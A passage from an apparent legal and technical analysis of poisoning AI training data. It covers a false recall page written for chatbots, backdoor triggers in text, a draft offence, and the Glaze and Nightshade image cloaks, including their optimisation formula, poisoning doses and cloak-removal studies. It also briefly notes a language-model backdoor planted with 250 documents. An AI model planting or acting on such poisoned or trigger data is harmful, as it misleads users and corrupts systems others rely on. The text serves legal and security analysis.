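Some site owners want a broader right to exclude crawlers. Atkinson's *In the Mood to Exclude* (2025) argues that courts could base such a right on trespass to chattels, the claim Intel brought unsuccessfully over a former employee's emails. Atkinson thinks courts have focused on a site's content, which the owner still has after a crawler copies it, and have overlooked that the website is itself property.

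Atkinson relies on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, which recognises a loss in the value of property as harm even if the property is physically unaffected. He says AI companies cause this loss when they answer questions with a site's material, because this diverts visitors who would have seen its advertisements or paid for subscriptions. He compares a scraper to someone who opens another person's backpack and copies a poem inside. The owner still has the poem, but also has a right to keep the stranger out of the backpack. Atkinson would require a site to use adequate technical barriers, so a robots.txt file alone would probably not be enough.

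The opposing argument begins with the rule in *Intel v. Hamidi*, which requires harm to the property or to the owner's use of it. A crawler that overloads a server meets that test, but one that copies a few pages doesn't. The visit to the server also probably doesn't cause the loss Atkinson describes. A rival who read the site in a browser and published a good summary could draw away the same readers, and nobody would call that trespass.

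Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the Amazon ruling alongside McCarthy, worries that if sites could create legal barriers simply by announcing them, people would risk liability whenever they visited a page without checking its terms. But he also notes that Amazon had clearly stated that it didn't want these agents, and he thinks site operators need some legal power to repel hostile visitors. He expects operators to claim more of that power than they need.

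A developer could use Atkinson's theory against the publishers who support it. If a fall in value is enough for a claim, a developer could say that poisoned text made its model less valuable, even though its servers were working normally. The stricter rule in *Hamidi* makes both the publisher's claim and the developer's claim difficult.

### What a refusal changes

A refusal is evidence of what each side knew. A developer that ignored one can't easily claim that the publisher invited it to train on the page. The refusal may also suggest that the publisher didn't intend to poison a corpus, since a poisoner has little reason to turn training crawlers away. This evidence is weaker if the publisher expected crawlers to disobey. In the kettle case, it would also be weaker if the woman had blocked GPTBot but allowed OAI-SearchBot, because she could still have reached chatbot users through search.

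The details of the refusal need checking before anyone relies on it. Robots.txt can change from day to day, so the relevant version is the one in force when the crawler visited. A developer may have obtained the page from an archive whose crawler had permission, and so may not have ignored any refusal. The refusal also belongs to whoever runs the site, so someone who plants a false comment on a stranger's blog can't use the blog owner's refusal as an excuse.

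A refusal can also affect the remedies available to a developer. Under the US doctrine of unclean hands, a court may deny an injunction to a claimant who behaved badly in the same matter. If a developer asked for an order to take down the woman's page, she could argue that the court should refuse because the developer had overridden her request. The developer could cite Stein's ruling to show that it had not bypassed any access control. Its position would be worse if it had evaded a CAPTCHA or had publicly promised to obey robots.txt. Many courts don't apply the doctrine to claims for money, and it is no defence to a criminal charge.

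The developer's own fault may reduce what it can recover. In negligence cases, most US states lower a claimant's compensation in proportion to its share of the blame, and a company that ignored refusals and trained on unchecked text would bear some of it. This rule would help a careless publisher more than a deliberate poisoner, because courts are much less willing to reduce what someone owes for harm caused on purpose.

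Even when a crawler lacked permission, the publisher has no general licence to cause harm. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a man who had broken into an empty farmhouse and been shot by a trap its owners had set. The owners could keep him out, but not by force likely to kill or seriously injure him. Corrupted text is rarely that dangerous, so the comparison is closest for something like false medical doses that could reach patients. The CFAA's damage offence fits this principle, because a developer that takes a page without permission has still not authorised the damage.

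A refusal also does not affect the rights of people who never ignored it. The kettle's manufacturer did not send a crawler to the woman's site, and neither did the shoppers who believed the chatbot. If the manufacturer sued her for trade libel, the three lines in her robots.txt file would not be a defence.

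## Deciding whether the page is protected speech

If the manufacturer sues the woman for trade libel, or a prosecutor charges her under the CFAA, she can argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects her page. The amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* traces this rule to *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 libel case.

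The amendment does not restrict private developers, so a developer may delete the woman's page from a corpus because of its content. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the amendment also protects a developer's choice of training data as a form of editorial control. On that view, the developer could challenge a law that required it to keep her page.

A court usually takes four questions in this order:

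1. Is the page expression at all?
2. Does it fall into a category that the amendment doesn't protect, such as fraud?
3. Is the law aimed at what the page says, or at something else, such as what it does to a computer?
4. How strong a justification does the government therefore need?

The woman's page easily passes the first test because it is an English sentence on a site that anyone can read. The page doesn't have to express an opinion or have artistic merit. Courts have protected even dry information, as Judge Newman noted in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for copying DVDs.

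### Lies and the unprotected categories

The woman's notice doesn't lose its protection just because she knows it is false. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez*, in which a member of a California water board had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act, the federal law that made such lies a crime. According to Justia's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court applied the "most exacting scrutiny" and required a direct causal link between the restriction and the injury the government wanted to prevent.

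Only four of the nine justices joined the main opinion, as U.S. Courts' *Holding* records. Justices Breyer and Kagan agreed that the law was invalid, but they would have applied a less demanding test to lies about easily verifiable facts. Whether a company has recalled a kettle is easy to verify, so the woman's defence would be weaker under their approach. Even so, lower courts have struck down bans on false campaign statements in Ohio, Minnesota and Massachusetts, according to Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI* (2024).

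In *United States v. Alvarez*, before the case reached the Supreme Court, the Ninth Circuit observed that every punishable lie had involved something more than a knowingly false statement. The judges warned that without that requirement, a legislature could make it a crime to lie about one's weight on a dating site.

In defamation, the extra element is harm to someone's reputation. A public figure must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Courts have often applied the same standard to trade libel, although the Supreme Court left that question open in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a dispute over a magazine's review of a loudspeaker. This standard would protect the man if he was merely careless, but not the woman, because she knew there had been no recall.

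The other main categories fit her page less well. It isn't fraud, because she has asked nobody for money or property. Commercial speech, such as an advertisement, loses its protection if it is misleading, which could matter if she posted the notice to sell a rival's kettle. The page isn't incitement either, because incitement is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, and choosing another kettle is lawful.

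A prosecutor might argue instead that the page is an integral part of a crime, like a robber's demand for cash. This reasoning is circular if publishing the page is the only crime. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court required a stronger justification than usual for applying a general criminal law to people whose relevant conduct was communicating a message. It upheld the law anyway because the case concerned support for terrorist groups, which a court would probably find more alarming than a false kettle recall.

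An honest mistake can stay protected even when it causes serious harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after they relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. Judge Sneed of the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability applied to the physical book but not to the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The ruling is strictly about liability law, though concern for free speech influenced it. It helps the man with the kettle more than the woman, because the publisher did not know about the errors.

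The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it considered technical tools, more like a compass than a work of ideas. An ordinary web page resembles the book, but a set of labelled scans offered for training medical software is closer to a chart, since its users rely on the labels and may never read them.

### Content, function and the level of scrutiny

A law aimed at the content of speech must satisfy strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law has to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The choice of test can decide a case, because the government usually loses under strict scrutiny and often wins under intermediate scrutiny.

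Computer code is the best guide to whether the page is protected speech, because the same text can inform a person and operate a machine. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but US export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit treated the code as expression because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do, but the majority considered the code's function inseparable from its expression, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent.

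Two years later, a different appeals court did separate them. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, with an article he had written about it. Eight film studios sued him. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that code can be speech. But it held that the ban on posting DeCSS was content-neutral, because it concerned the program's ability to instruct a computer, not anything a reader might learn from it. The judges compared the program to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. They applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban.

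A prosecutor could use this reasoning against someone who publishes a backdoor. The CFAA forbids damage to computers regardless of the offender's message, and a page that pairs an odd phrase with nonsense does its damage without communicating anything to a reader. A court would then apply intermediate scrutiny, which the government would probably satisfy.

The recall notice is different because a model that learns it errs by repeating the notice's claim. If a court calls that repetition "damage", the woman's guilt depends on the content of what she wrote, and strict scrutiny should apply. The government could plausibly claim a compelling interest in stopping false safety warnings. It would have more trouble showing a direct causal link to the harm, since current methods can't prove that one ordinary page influenced a large commercial model. There are also less restrictive remedies, since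 a search provider can exclude the page and the manufacturer can sue for trade libel.

Courts also prefer true speech as the remedy for false speech, but the government has a better argument here than it had in *Alvarez*. Newspapers could expose Alvarez's lie to the same public that had heard it. The manufacturer can publish a denial, but it can't make a chatbot show the denial alongside the false answer, and it may never learn who received that answer.

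### Text addressed to a machine

The woman's notice may differ legally from other false statements because she wrote it for chatbots, and US courts have not settled whether text addressed to a machine counts as speech.

The argument that such text is a tool begins with *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*. A company sold a program called Recurrence that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its advertisements told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". The regulator said the company had to register as a trading adviser, and the company replied that the signals were protected speech. Judge Sack (2000) rejected that defence. Because the words were meant to produce action without engaging the customer's mind, he saw no relevant difference between this system and one that sent its signals straight to a computer.

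The Second Circuit drew on that decision in *Corley* when it described a programmer's communication to a computer as "never protected". If a model is simply a machine that text adjusts, an author who writes for it is operating equipment. The equipment also belongs to someone else, which makes the author's claim to a constitutional right less attractive.

Sack warned against reading his decision too broadly. He did not suggest that all orders, such as those given to waiters or soldiers, lose their protection. He also accepted that some customers had used Recurrence only for advice, in which case its signals might well have been protected speech.

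The opposing argument is that a model's users are human readers who receive the page's content through the model. A press release addressed to a reporter is still speech to the newspaper's readers, even though the reporter may rewrite it or throw it away. EFF argues that people have a right to receive speech, including the information in a chatbot's answers, even when the speaker had no right of their own. Barthold similarly defends Americans' right to encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves.

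On this view, *Vartuli* helps the woman. Recurrence passed a mechanical command through a person, while her notice passes through a machine to a shopper, who then decides what to buy. The comparison works best for retrieval, where a chatbot may quote her page and link to it. In training, her sentence becomes one small influence among billions, so it is harder to say that the eventual answer delivers her message.

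Much recent scholarship is about a model's output, and its conclusions don't transfer directly to the pages a model learns from. In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) propose that words count as speech only if the speaker knows what they are saying when they say it. Much of a chatbot's output would fail this test because its developer doesn't know what it will write next. The woman knows exactly what her page says, so it would pass.

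*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) places AI output in less protected categories and compares regulating it to rules about listening or loudspeakers. A court that agreed would still have to treat her page as speech to the people who visit it, but the argument based on people who read it indirectly, through a model's output, would be weaker. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks many chatbot answers are protected.

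There is little case law on output either. According to Lyons, the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* reports that the case, against the companion service Character.AI, settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. In another case, a radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The judge applied ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI, without treating ChatGPT as a special kind of speaker.

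The closest appellate guidance is a case about files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people without a manufacturer's licence, and the publisher Defense Distributed challenged the law. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit held that purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment (Krause, 2026). The publisher lost because it did not explain in its complaint what the files communicated.

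Krause listed five things for courts to examine, including whether the code passes between people or from a person to a machine. The table shows how they apply to two pages. Krause's test is for computer code, so applying it to English prose means guessing what a court might do.

| Factor | False recall on an open page | Odd phrase paired with nonsense, shown only to bots |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Plain English | Text with no ordinary meaning |
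| Use | People can read it, and software collects it | Software trains on it |
| Intended recipient | Chatbots and, through them, shoppers | A model in training |
| Purpose | To make people think a kettle is dangerous | To make a model fail when it meets the phrase |
| Message | A false claim about a product | None |

The first page looks like speech on most of these factors, and the second on none. The hardest case is a recall notice that people could read but that the woman deliberately shows only to bots. A court would protect it if it cared most about the message, but might not if it cared most about the recipient. The page should probably still count as speech, because she wants people to believe what it says. Trade libel law would then deal with the falsehood.

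*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the ruling "a new test and a new obstacle", and publishers must now show that their code is expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reported in September that the Court had told New Jersey to respond. This step comes before the justices decide whether to hear a case, so it is weak evidence of how they would rule.

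How much a person contributed to the text may also matter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who gives an AI system only a broad political goal and leaves it to choose the targets and write the posts. It considers whether courts could borrow from copyright law, where people have been working out for nearly a decade when to protect machine-generated work. This problem doesn't arise for the woman, who wrote her sentence herself, but it would for someone who told an agent to ruin a kettle company and never saw the pages it published.

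### Article 10 of the European Convention

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, expressly covers the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", so a chatbot's users would not have to rely on a right that judges had inferred. But it also permits restrictions that are prescribed by law, pursue a listed aim such as protecting the reputation or rights of others, and are "necessary in a democratic society". Judges applying it weigh the speech against the harm in each case and rely much less on fixed categories and levels of scrutiny than US courts do.

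In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered an order, won by a trade association, that stopped a researcher from saying that food from microwave ovens was a danger to health. Few scientists agreed with him, but the court found that the order violated Article 10 because it censored his views in a public debate about health. Unlike the woman, though, he believed what he wrote.

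Falsehood alone does not decide the case under Article 10 either. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the Court ruled for a lawyer whom Ukraine had convicted for handing out copies of a forged newspaper that reported the president's death. The Ukrainian courts had not shown that he meant to deceive voters. If evidence showed that the woman meant to deceive shoppers, a modest award to the manufacturer would probably be lawful. A prison sentence would be much harder to justify, because the Court also weighs the severity of the penalty.

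The European Convention on Human Rights also offers some support for counting people who receive a page's content indirectly as its readers. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a case about satellite television, the Court held that Article 10 protects the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as its content. But a trained model, unlike a satellite dish, does not deliver content unchanged.

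### A ban on "degrading" AI models

If a US legislature tried to avoid these difficulties by making it a crime to publish "content intended to degrade an AI model", the law would probably not survive a First Amendment challenge.

The wording is vague. A criminal law is invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. "Degrade" could mean lowering a model's test scores, making it wrong about one kettle, or making it less willing to recommend a product. The word "intended" excludes people who cause harm by accident, but leaves unclear which results people must not intend. By contrast, the trial judge in the New Jersey case rejected a vagueness claim because that law gave fair notice of the types of files it banned and what people could not use them for. The word "degrade" would face a similar problem under Article 10, which requires that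 people be able to foresee how a law will apply to them.

The ban is also overbroad, meaning it would punish a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it could lawfully punish. It doesn't require that the content be false, that anyone train on it, or that anyone be harmed. A comedian who posts absurd cooking tips to embarrass a chatbot would be guilty, and a security researcher who publishes examples that expose a model's weaknesses might be too. The Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act even though that law covered only lies.

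Viewpoint discrimination is a closer question. The ban punishes people who want to make models worse but not those who want to make them better, so an opponent of AI could argue that it favors one side. Krause discusses *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on the sale of prescription data because the state wanted to suppress marketing that conflicted with its goals. A prosecutor would answer that a law against sabotage applies regardless of the saboteur's opinions. That answer is convincing if "degrade" means technical failure, but not if an official can call a model degraded because it has started to repeat criticism of the government, which the vague wording permits.

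Congress repaired the Stolen Valor Act by narrowing it. The Free Speech Center's *United States v. Alvarez* notes that the new version covers fraudulent claims about military service made to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. A similar repair here might read:

> A person commits an offence by making data available for automated collection if the person (a) knows that a developer is likely to train a model on the data, (b) intends the data to make the trained model carry out a harmful act, or fail at a task that others rely on, when its input contains a trigger, and (c) intentionally causes physical injury or at least $5,000 in losses by doing so. This section does not apply to good-faith security research, or to information or opinion that a person publishes for people to consider.

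Clause (b) limits the offence to backdoors, where the case for treating text as a tool is strongest. Clause (c) requires harm, which the original ban did not, and takes its threshold from the CFAA. The wording "making data available" avoids the dispute over whether someone who only publishes a page has caused a transmission.

Neither kettle page would be a crime under this version. The manufacturer would still have its trade libel claim against the woman, and prosecutors could still charge fraud if she used the notice to obtain money. But the law would not cover some serious conduct. A person who planted a backdoor that nobody triggered would have caused no injury, so prosecutors could charge that person only with a separate offence of attempt. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the data caused the model's behaviour, which usually requires the developer's records.

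The final exemption would probably cause the most litigation. Someone could hide a trigger in a readable article about kettles and claim to be writing for people. A court would then have to separate what the article communicates from what the trigger does. The *Bernstein* majority thought this kind of separation was impossible for source code, but the *Corley* court managed it for DeCSS.

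## Judging altered images: Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that slightly alter a picture before an artist posts it online. The picture looks almost the same to people, but an AI image generator that trains on it learns something wrong. This kind of alteration is called an image cloak. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago wrote both programs for artists who don't want AI companies to train on their work without permission. According to the website of LightShed, a project that defeats image cloaks, the two programs together have more than 8.8 million downloads.

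Suppose an illustrator paints dogs in watercolour and shows the paintings on his site. Anyone who wants new pictures in his style can download some of them and fine-tune an image generator, which means training a finished model a little further on a few examples. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The Glaze tool protects the illustrator's style against such copying. Nightshade is aimed at companies that collect pictures in bulk to train a general image generator, and it corrupts a concept, such as "dog", for everyone who uses the resulting model.

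### How the programs alter a picture

Most current image generators don't learn directly from pixels. A feature extractor first converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that represent things such as shape, colour and texture. Glaze and Nightshade both search for a change to the pixels that people will hardly notice but that moves the features a long way. In a common notation, they solve this problem:

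minimise D(F(x + δ), F(y)) by choosing δ, subject to V(δ) < p

- x is the original picture, and δ is the change to its pixels.
- F is the feature extractor, so F(x + δ) gives the features of the altered picture.
- y is a target picture whose features the program tries to match.
- D is the distance between two sets of features.
- V estimates how visible the change is to people, and p is the limit on visibility.

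The main difference is the choice of y. Glaze picks a style unlike the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's oil painting, and uses other software to repaint the picture in that style. Because the target shows the same dog in the same place, the program uses its small allowance of visible change on style alone. Shan and colleagues found that earlier cloaks, designed to defeat face recognition, failed against image generators because they used up the allowance on everything else in the picture. A model fine-tuned on the illustrator's glazed work associates his name with a blend of watercolour and Van Gogh.

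Nightshade uses a target that shows a different subject. To corrupt "dog", the program might take an AI-generated picture of a cat and alter the illustrator's painting of a dog until its features resemble those of the cat picture. The caption still reads "a dog", which matches what people see. A model that trains on enough of these pairs learns to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

The changes are sometimes visible. Nightshade's developers warn that the alterations show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds (MediaNama, 2024), so they are more noticeable in a cartoon than in a painting of a forest.

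### What the first experiments found

To test Glaze, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, on the work of four living artists and many historical ones. They asked other artists whether the protection had worked. For the living artists' work, these judges called it successful in about 94% of their answers, compared with under 5% when the pictures had no cloak. The figure was still 87% when only a quarter of an artist's online work had a cloak, which matters to anyone who posted pictures for years before the program existed.

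Shan, Ding and colleagues reported the Nightshade results in *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). Fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version. With 100 pictures, the model drew the wrong thing 85% of the time, and with 200, 96% of the time. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release.

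The figure of 100 comes from an experiment in which the team took the finished Stable Diffusion XL model and trained it further on 100,000 clean pictures (an appendix gives 50,000) together with the poisoned ones. About 0.1% of the captions in a large public collection mention "dog", so 100,000 clean pictures would include only about 100 of dogs. The poisoned pictures had to outweigh those and the effect of the model's earlier training.

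Corrupting a model trained from scratch on a large collection would take far more poisoned pictures. When the team trained a small model from scratch, Nightshade needed about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones related to the concept. LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures, has roughly 620,000 related to dragons. If the same ratio held at that scale, corrupting "dragon" would take about 12,000 poisoned pictures, too many for one illustrator but feasible for a large group that agreed on a target. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in language models needed only 250 documents at every model size, probably because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger and so doesn't counteract the poisoned documents.

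The damage also spread to concepts nobody had targeted. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing after the team poisoned one concept. Distance is how far apart two concepts are in the model's representation of words.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Wrong with 100 poisoned pictures | Wrong with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
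| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" also spoiled images of "puppy" and "husky", while distant concepts stayed at about the normal error rate. Some of the damage spread through related meaning rather than similar wording. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled images requested as a painting by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan.

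With 100 poisoned pictures for each of 250 concepts, the model became worse at drawing almost anything. Those 25,000 poisoned pictures were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, making up a fifth of the total, so the result is weak evidence about what scattered artists could do to a commercial model.

### Later attacks on the protection

Glaze scored lower in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which tested it and two similar programs, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. The researchers fine-tuned one model on an artist's cloaked pictures and another on the originals, then asked people which model's output was better or closer to the artist's style. People would choose the model trained on cloaked pictures half the time if the cloak did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

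People chose the model trained on glazed pictures about 30% of the time even when the team didn't try to defeat Glaze and just used a different, widely available training program. After the team cleaned the pictures with ordinary image software, the median rose above 40% for all three kinds of cloak. A copier who tried four methods and kept the best result for each picture did at least as well as one who had the originals. The judges were paid online workers because most artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. A professional might notice flaws that the workers missed, but the illustrator's customers might miss them too.

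Hönig and colleagues told the Chicago team before publishing, and the team released Glaze 2.1 in response. *GLEAN* (2024), which presents a cloak-removal method trained on that version, also reports promising results. The University of Chicago's *Glaze* page now offers version 2.2. Updates can't fully solve the problem, because once an artist publishes a picture, a copier can wait for a better removal method. A new version also doesn't protect a picture that someone has already downloaded.

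Hönig and colleagues didn't test Nightshade, but Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues did in *LightShed* (2025). Their software learns the traces a cloaking program leaves from examples made with that program. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, raised no false alarms on clean ones, and could remove the poison. In 2023, a standard filter that checks whether a caption matches its picture caught only 47% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

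A developer who uses software like this to discard every cloaked picture won't train on the illustrator's work, which is what the illustrator wanted. Shawn Shan, who led the research on both programs, tells Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that "we also win in those cases". If the developer instead uses it to remove the cloak and trains on the cleaned picture, the illustrator has lost. The US ban on circumventing access controls probably wouldn't help him, because a cloak doesn't stop anyone from opening the picture.

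The evidence from 2026 also favours the copier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that general-purpose image models, including one from OpenAI, could remove six kinds of protection without any adaptation. Newer and larger models did this better. The team tested how well cleaned pictures kept an artist's style using pictures protected with Mist, so that test is indirect evidence about Glaze and Nightshade. Defences are improving too. *BlurGuard* (2025), a protection against AI editing, did better than earlier protections on nearly every measure in its developers' tests on newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1.

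None of these experiments shows that Nightshade has corrupted a commercial image generator. A company that claimed such damage would need to explain why it hadn't filtered its data, since a published method could find the altered pictures. Some artists use the programs without expecting the protection to last. The illustrator Eva Toorenent, who protects every new work with both, told Communications of the ACM that they give her "a sense of security today" even if someone breaks them later.

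### Why a shield is easier to defend

Both programs alter training samples to mislead a model, so both meet most of the security definitions of poisoning, and Shan and colleagues call Nightshade a poisoning attack. The same points favour the illustrator whichever program he uses. He made the painting, posted it on his own site and sent nothing to any developer, and neither the picture nor its caption misleads visitors. The painting is plainly protected speech, although a US court might treat the hidden alteration as a function separate from the art, as the Second Circuit did with the program for unlocking DVDs.

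The two programs differ in whom they harm. Glaze mainly affects a person who fine-tunes a model on the illustrator's work. The copier gets a poor imitation of the illustrator's style but still has the original generator, which works as well as before. This is hard to describe as damage under the CFAA, because the copier has only failed to gain an ability. The copier can also avoid the harm by not using the illustrator's pictures.

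Nightshade mainly harms the people who use the image generator. A teacher who asks for a dog and gets a cat didn't take anybody's painting and probably doesn't know what the model trained on. Nightshade can also harm other artists. When Shan and colleagues poisoned an art style with 200 pictures, more than 90% of requests naming artists who worked in that style failed, though the requests never mentioned the style. An artist who had licensed her work to the company and earned money when people used it could lose income because a stranger objected to training.

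The damage is also easier to prove than with most poisoned text, because a picture of a cat is clearly wrong when someone asks for a dog, and a developer can count how often the model makes that mistake. The developer would still have to link the mistakes to one illustrator's pictures, and 20 paintings of dogs would rarely be enough to cause them.

Intent would be the main dispute in a prosecution. The Chicago team's stated goal, as quoted by VentureBeat, is "not to break models" but to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that companies choose to pay for licences. The illustrator could say that he hoped nobody would train on his work. A prosecutor would answer that Nightshade raises the cost by damaging models, and that a good motive doesn't cancel an intent to cause damage. Shan's explanation to Keegan, that "it will damage your model if you take my data", would help the prosecutor.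 There is no such admission about Glaze, because its whole purpose is to make a copier fail.

The best reason for using Nightshade anyway is that Glaze can't do the same job. When Shan and colleagues tried Glaze's method on a general model, they needed about 800 pictures to corrupt a concept, about as many as with crudely mislabelled pictures. Glaze works when most of the training pictures are cloaked, as in fine-tuning, but one artist's work is a tiny part of a general corpus. The team also argues that artists have no other effective way to protect their work, since a company can ignore an opt-out and the artist can't reliably find out. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that Ben Zhao, who leads the project, compares the program to putting hot sauce in a lunch that colleagues keep stealing.

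In Zhao's comparison, though, only the thief eats the lunch, while a company that trains on the illustrator's painting offers the resulting model to millions of people. The company is partly to blame for any harm to them, since it chose to take the picture and could have tested the model before release. But its fault doesn't make the users responsible. Shan accepts that there may be "collateral damage", but thinks it is worth it because artists have so little power against large companies. That is a reasonable argument about fairness between artists and companies, but it would be a weak answer to the artist who lost licensing income.

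AI companies have said little in public about Nightshade. Shan and colleagues informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about it before publishing. Soon after the first version of the paper appeared, Shan told Keegan that companies didn't talk much about poisoning, so he couldn't tell whether it worried them or they already had a way around it. VentureBeat reports the complaint that Nightshade amounts to a cyberattack, but it came from web users, not companies. Companies may also want cloaks of their own, and a rule that treated every cloak as sabotage would cover those too. *RAPID* (2026) describes a way for an image service to stop rivals from training on the pictures it generates, and compares it with adapted versions of Glaze and Nightshade.

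### Researchers and people who rely on image descriptions

Unlicensed training isn't always unlawful. A university team that relies on the EU's copyright exception for scientific research would collect the same altered pictures as a company that ignored a refusal, and nothing in the pictures would warn the team. The illustrator could reduce this harm by stating on his site that he has altered his pictures. The notice would make them easier to filter out, but that shouldn't bother someone who only wants to keep them out of training. It would also make the alterations a more effective deterrent, since a company has to know about them to be deterred.

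Software that describes pictures for blind people seems to work fairly well on images altered by either program. Shan and colleagues ran captioning software on glazed paintings, which it still described correctly, probably because Glaze changes style and captions mostly concern content. In a separate test on Nightshade pictures, the captions often named the concept that people would see, or a related one, so a user would usually hear that a picture of a dog showed a dog. Both tests used captioning models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how current assistants respond, and neither study tested the software with blind users.

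### False labels and advertising

A false label removes most of the illustrator's defences. Someone might, for example, upload 1,000 photographs of cats to a shared dataset and label them all "dog". Shan and colleagues tried this simple attack before they built Nightshade. With 1,000 mislabelled pictures, it corrupted a concept more than 90% of the time, but the standard caption filter caught 89% of the pictures.

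The uploader's conduct is worse than the illustrator's, even though the technique is cruder. The labels are false to people as well as to software. The uploader adds the pictures to a collection that belongs to others, probably against its rules. Its users may be students or hospital researchers who have permission to train on everything in it, so the uploader can't claim to be resisting unauthorised copying. A prosecutor could also show a transmission more easily, because the uploader chose where to send the data. Uploading Nightshade pictures to the same dataset would be nearly as hard to defend if the uploader had told its managers that the files were unaltered.

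An artist can also use a false label on their own website, which Shan describes to Keegan as the trivial version of the attack. The artist posts a picture of a cat and writes "a picture of a dog" in its alt text, the hidden description that browsers read aloud to blind visitors. This harms accessibility immediately, whether or not a crawler ever visits. Search engines that rely on alt text may also index the picture wrongly. Because Nightshade leaves the description accurate, an artist who wants to mislead models has much less excuse for using false alt text.

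Advertising is a harder case because the picture and the caption can both be accurate. Shan and colleagues suggest that a poisoner could make a model draw Teslas when people ask for a "luxury car". A car maker might do this by posting altered photographs of luxury cars on its own site, each with a true caption. Shan and colleagues also mention political uses, such as making a model produce offensive pictures in response to a politician's name. When Keegan asked about the commercial uses, Shan compared them to digital locks on films and music, which protect copyright but which companies have also misused.

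The car maker and the illustrator use the same method, so a rule about technique can't separate them. A more useful test is whether the publisher would be content if every developer skipped the altered pictures. The illustrator would be, because he wants to keep his work out of training. The car maker would have wasted its money, since the advertisement works only if a model learns from it. The publisher's conduct is often evidence of which result it wants. A publisher who blocks training crawlers and announces the alterations is probably trying to keep its pictures out, while one who invites crawlers in and hides the alterations probably wants them to be collected.

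Shan and colleagues' Disney example falls between the two. They imagine the company altering its pictures of Cinderella so that generators draw a generic replacement. Disney would be content if developers left its pictures out of training, so its purpose resembles the illustrator's. But the example also has Disney agreeing with other owners on how to poison "mermaid", a word that no company owns. A small studio that had licensed its own mermaid drawings for training would then have a fair complaint against Disney and the other owners, because the model couldn't draw mermaids.

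## Judging crawler traps and pages that feed bots false text

Some site owners publish pages meant only for crawlers, unlike a painting altered with Nightshade, which people can still enjoy. Suppose a volunteer runs a site of free repair guides, and AI crawlers use up the bandwidth she pays for. She disallows them in her robots.txt file, but they keep coming. She could block them or send them generated pages. Whether she is defending her site or poisoning someone's data depends largely on what she puts in those pages.

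### Three designs

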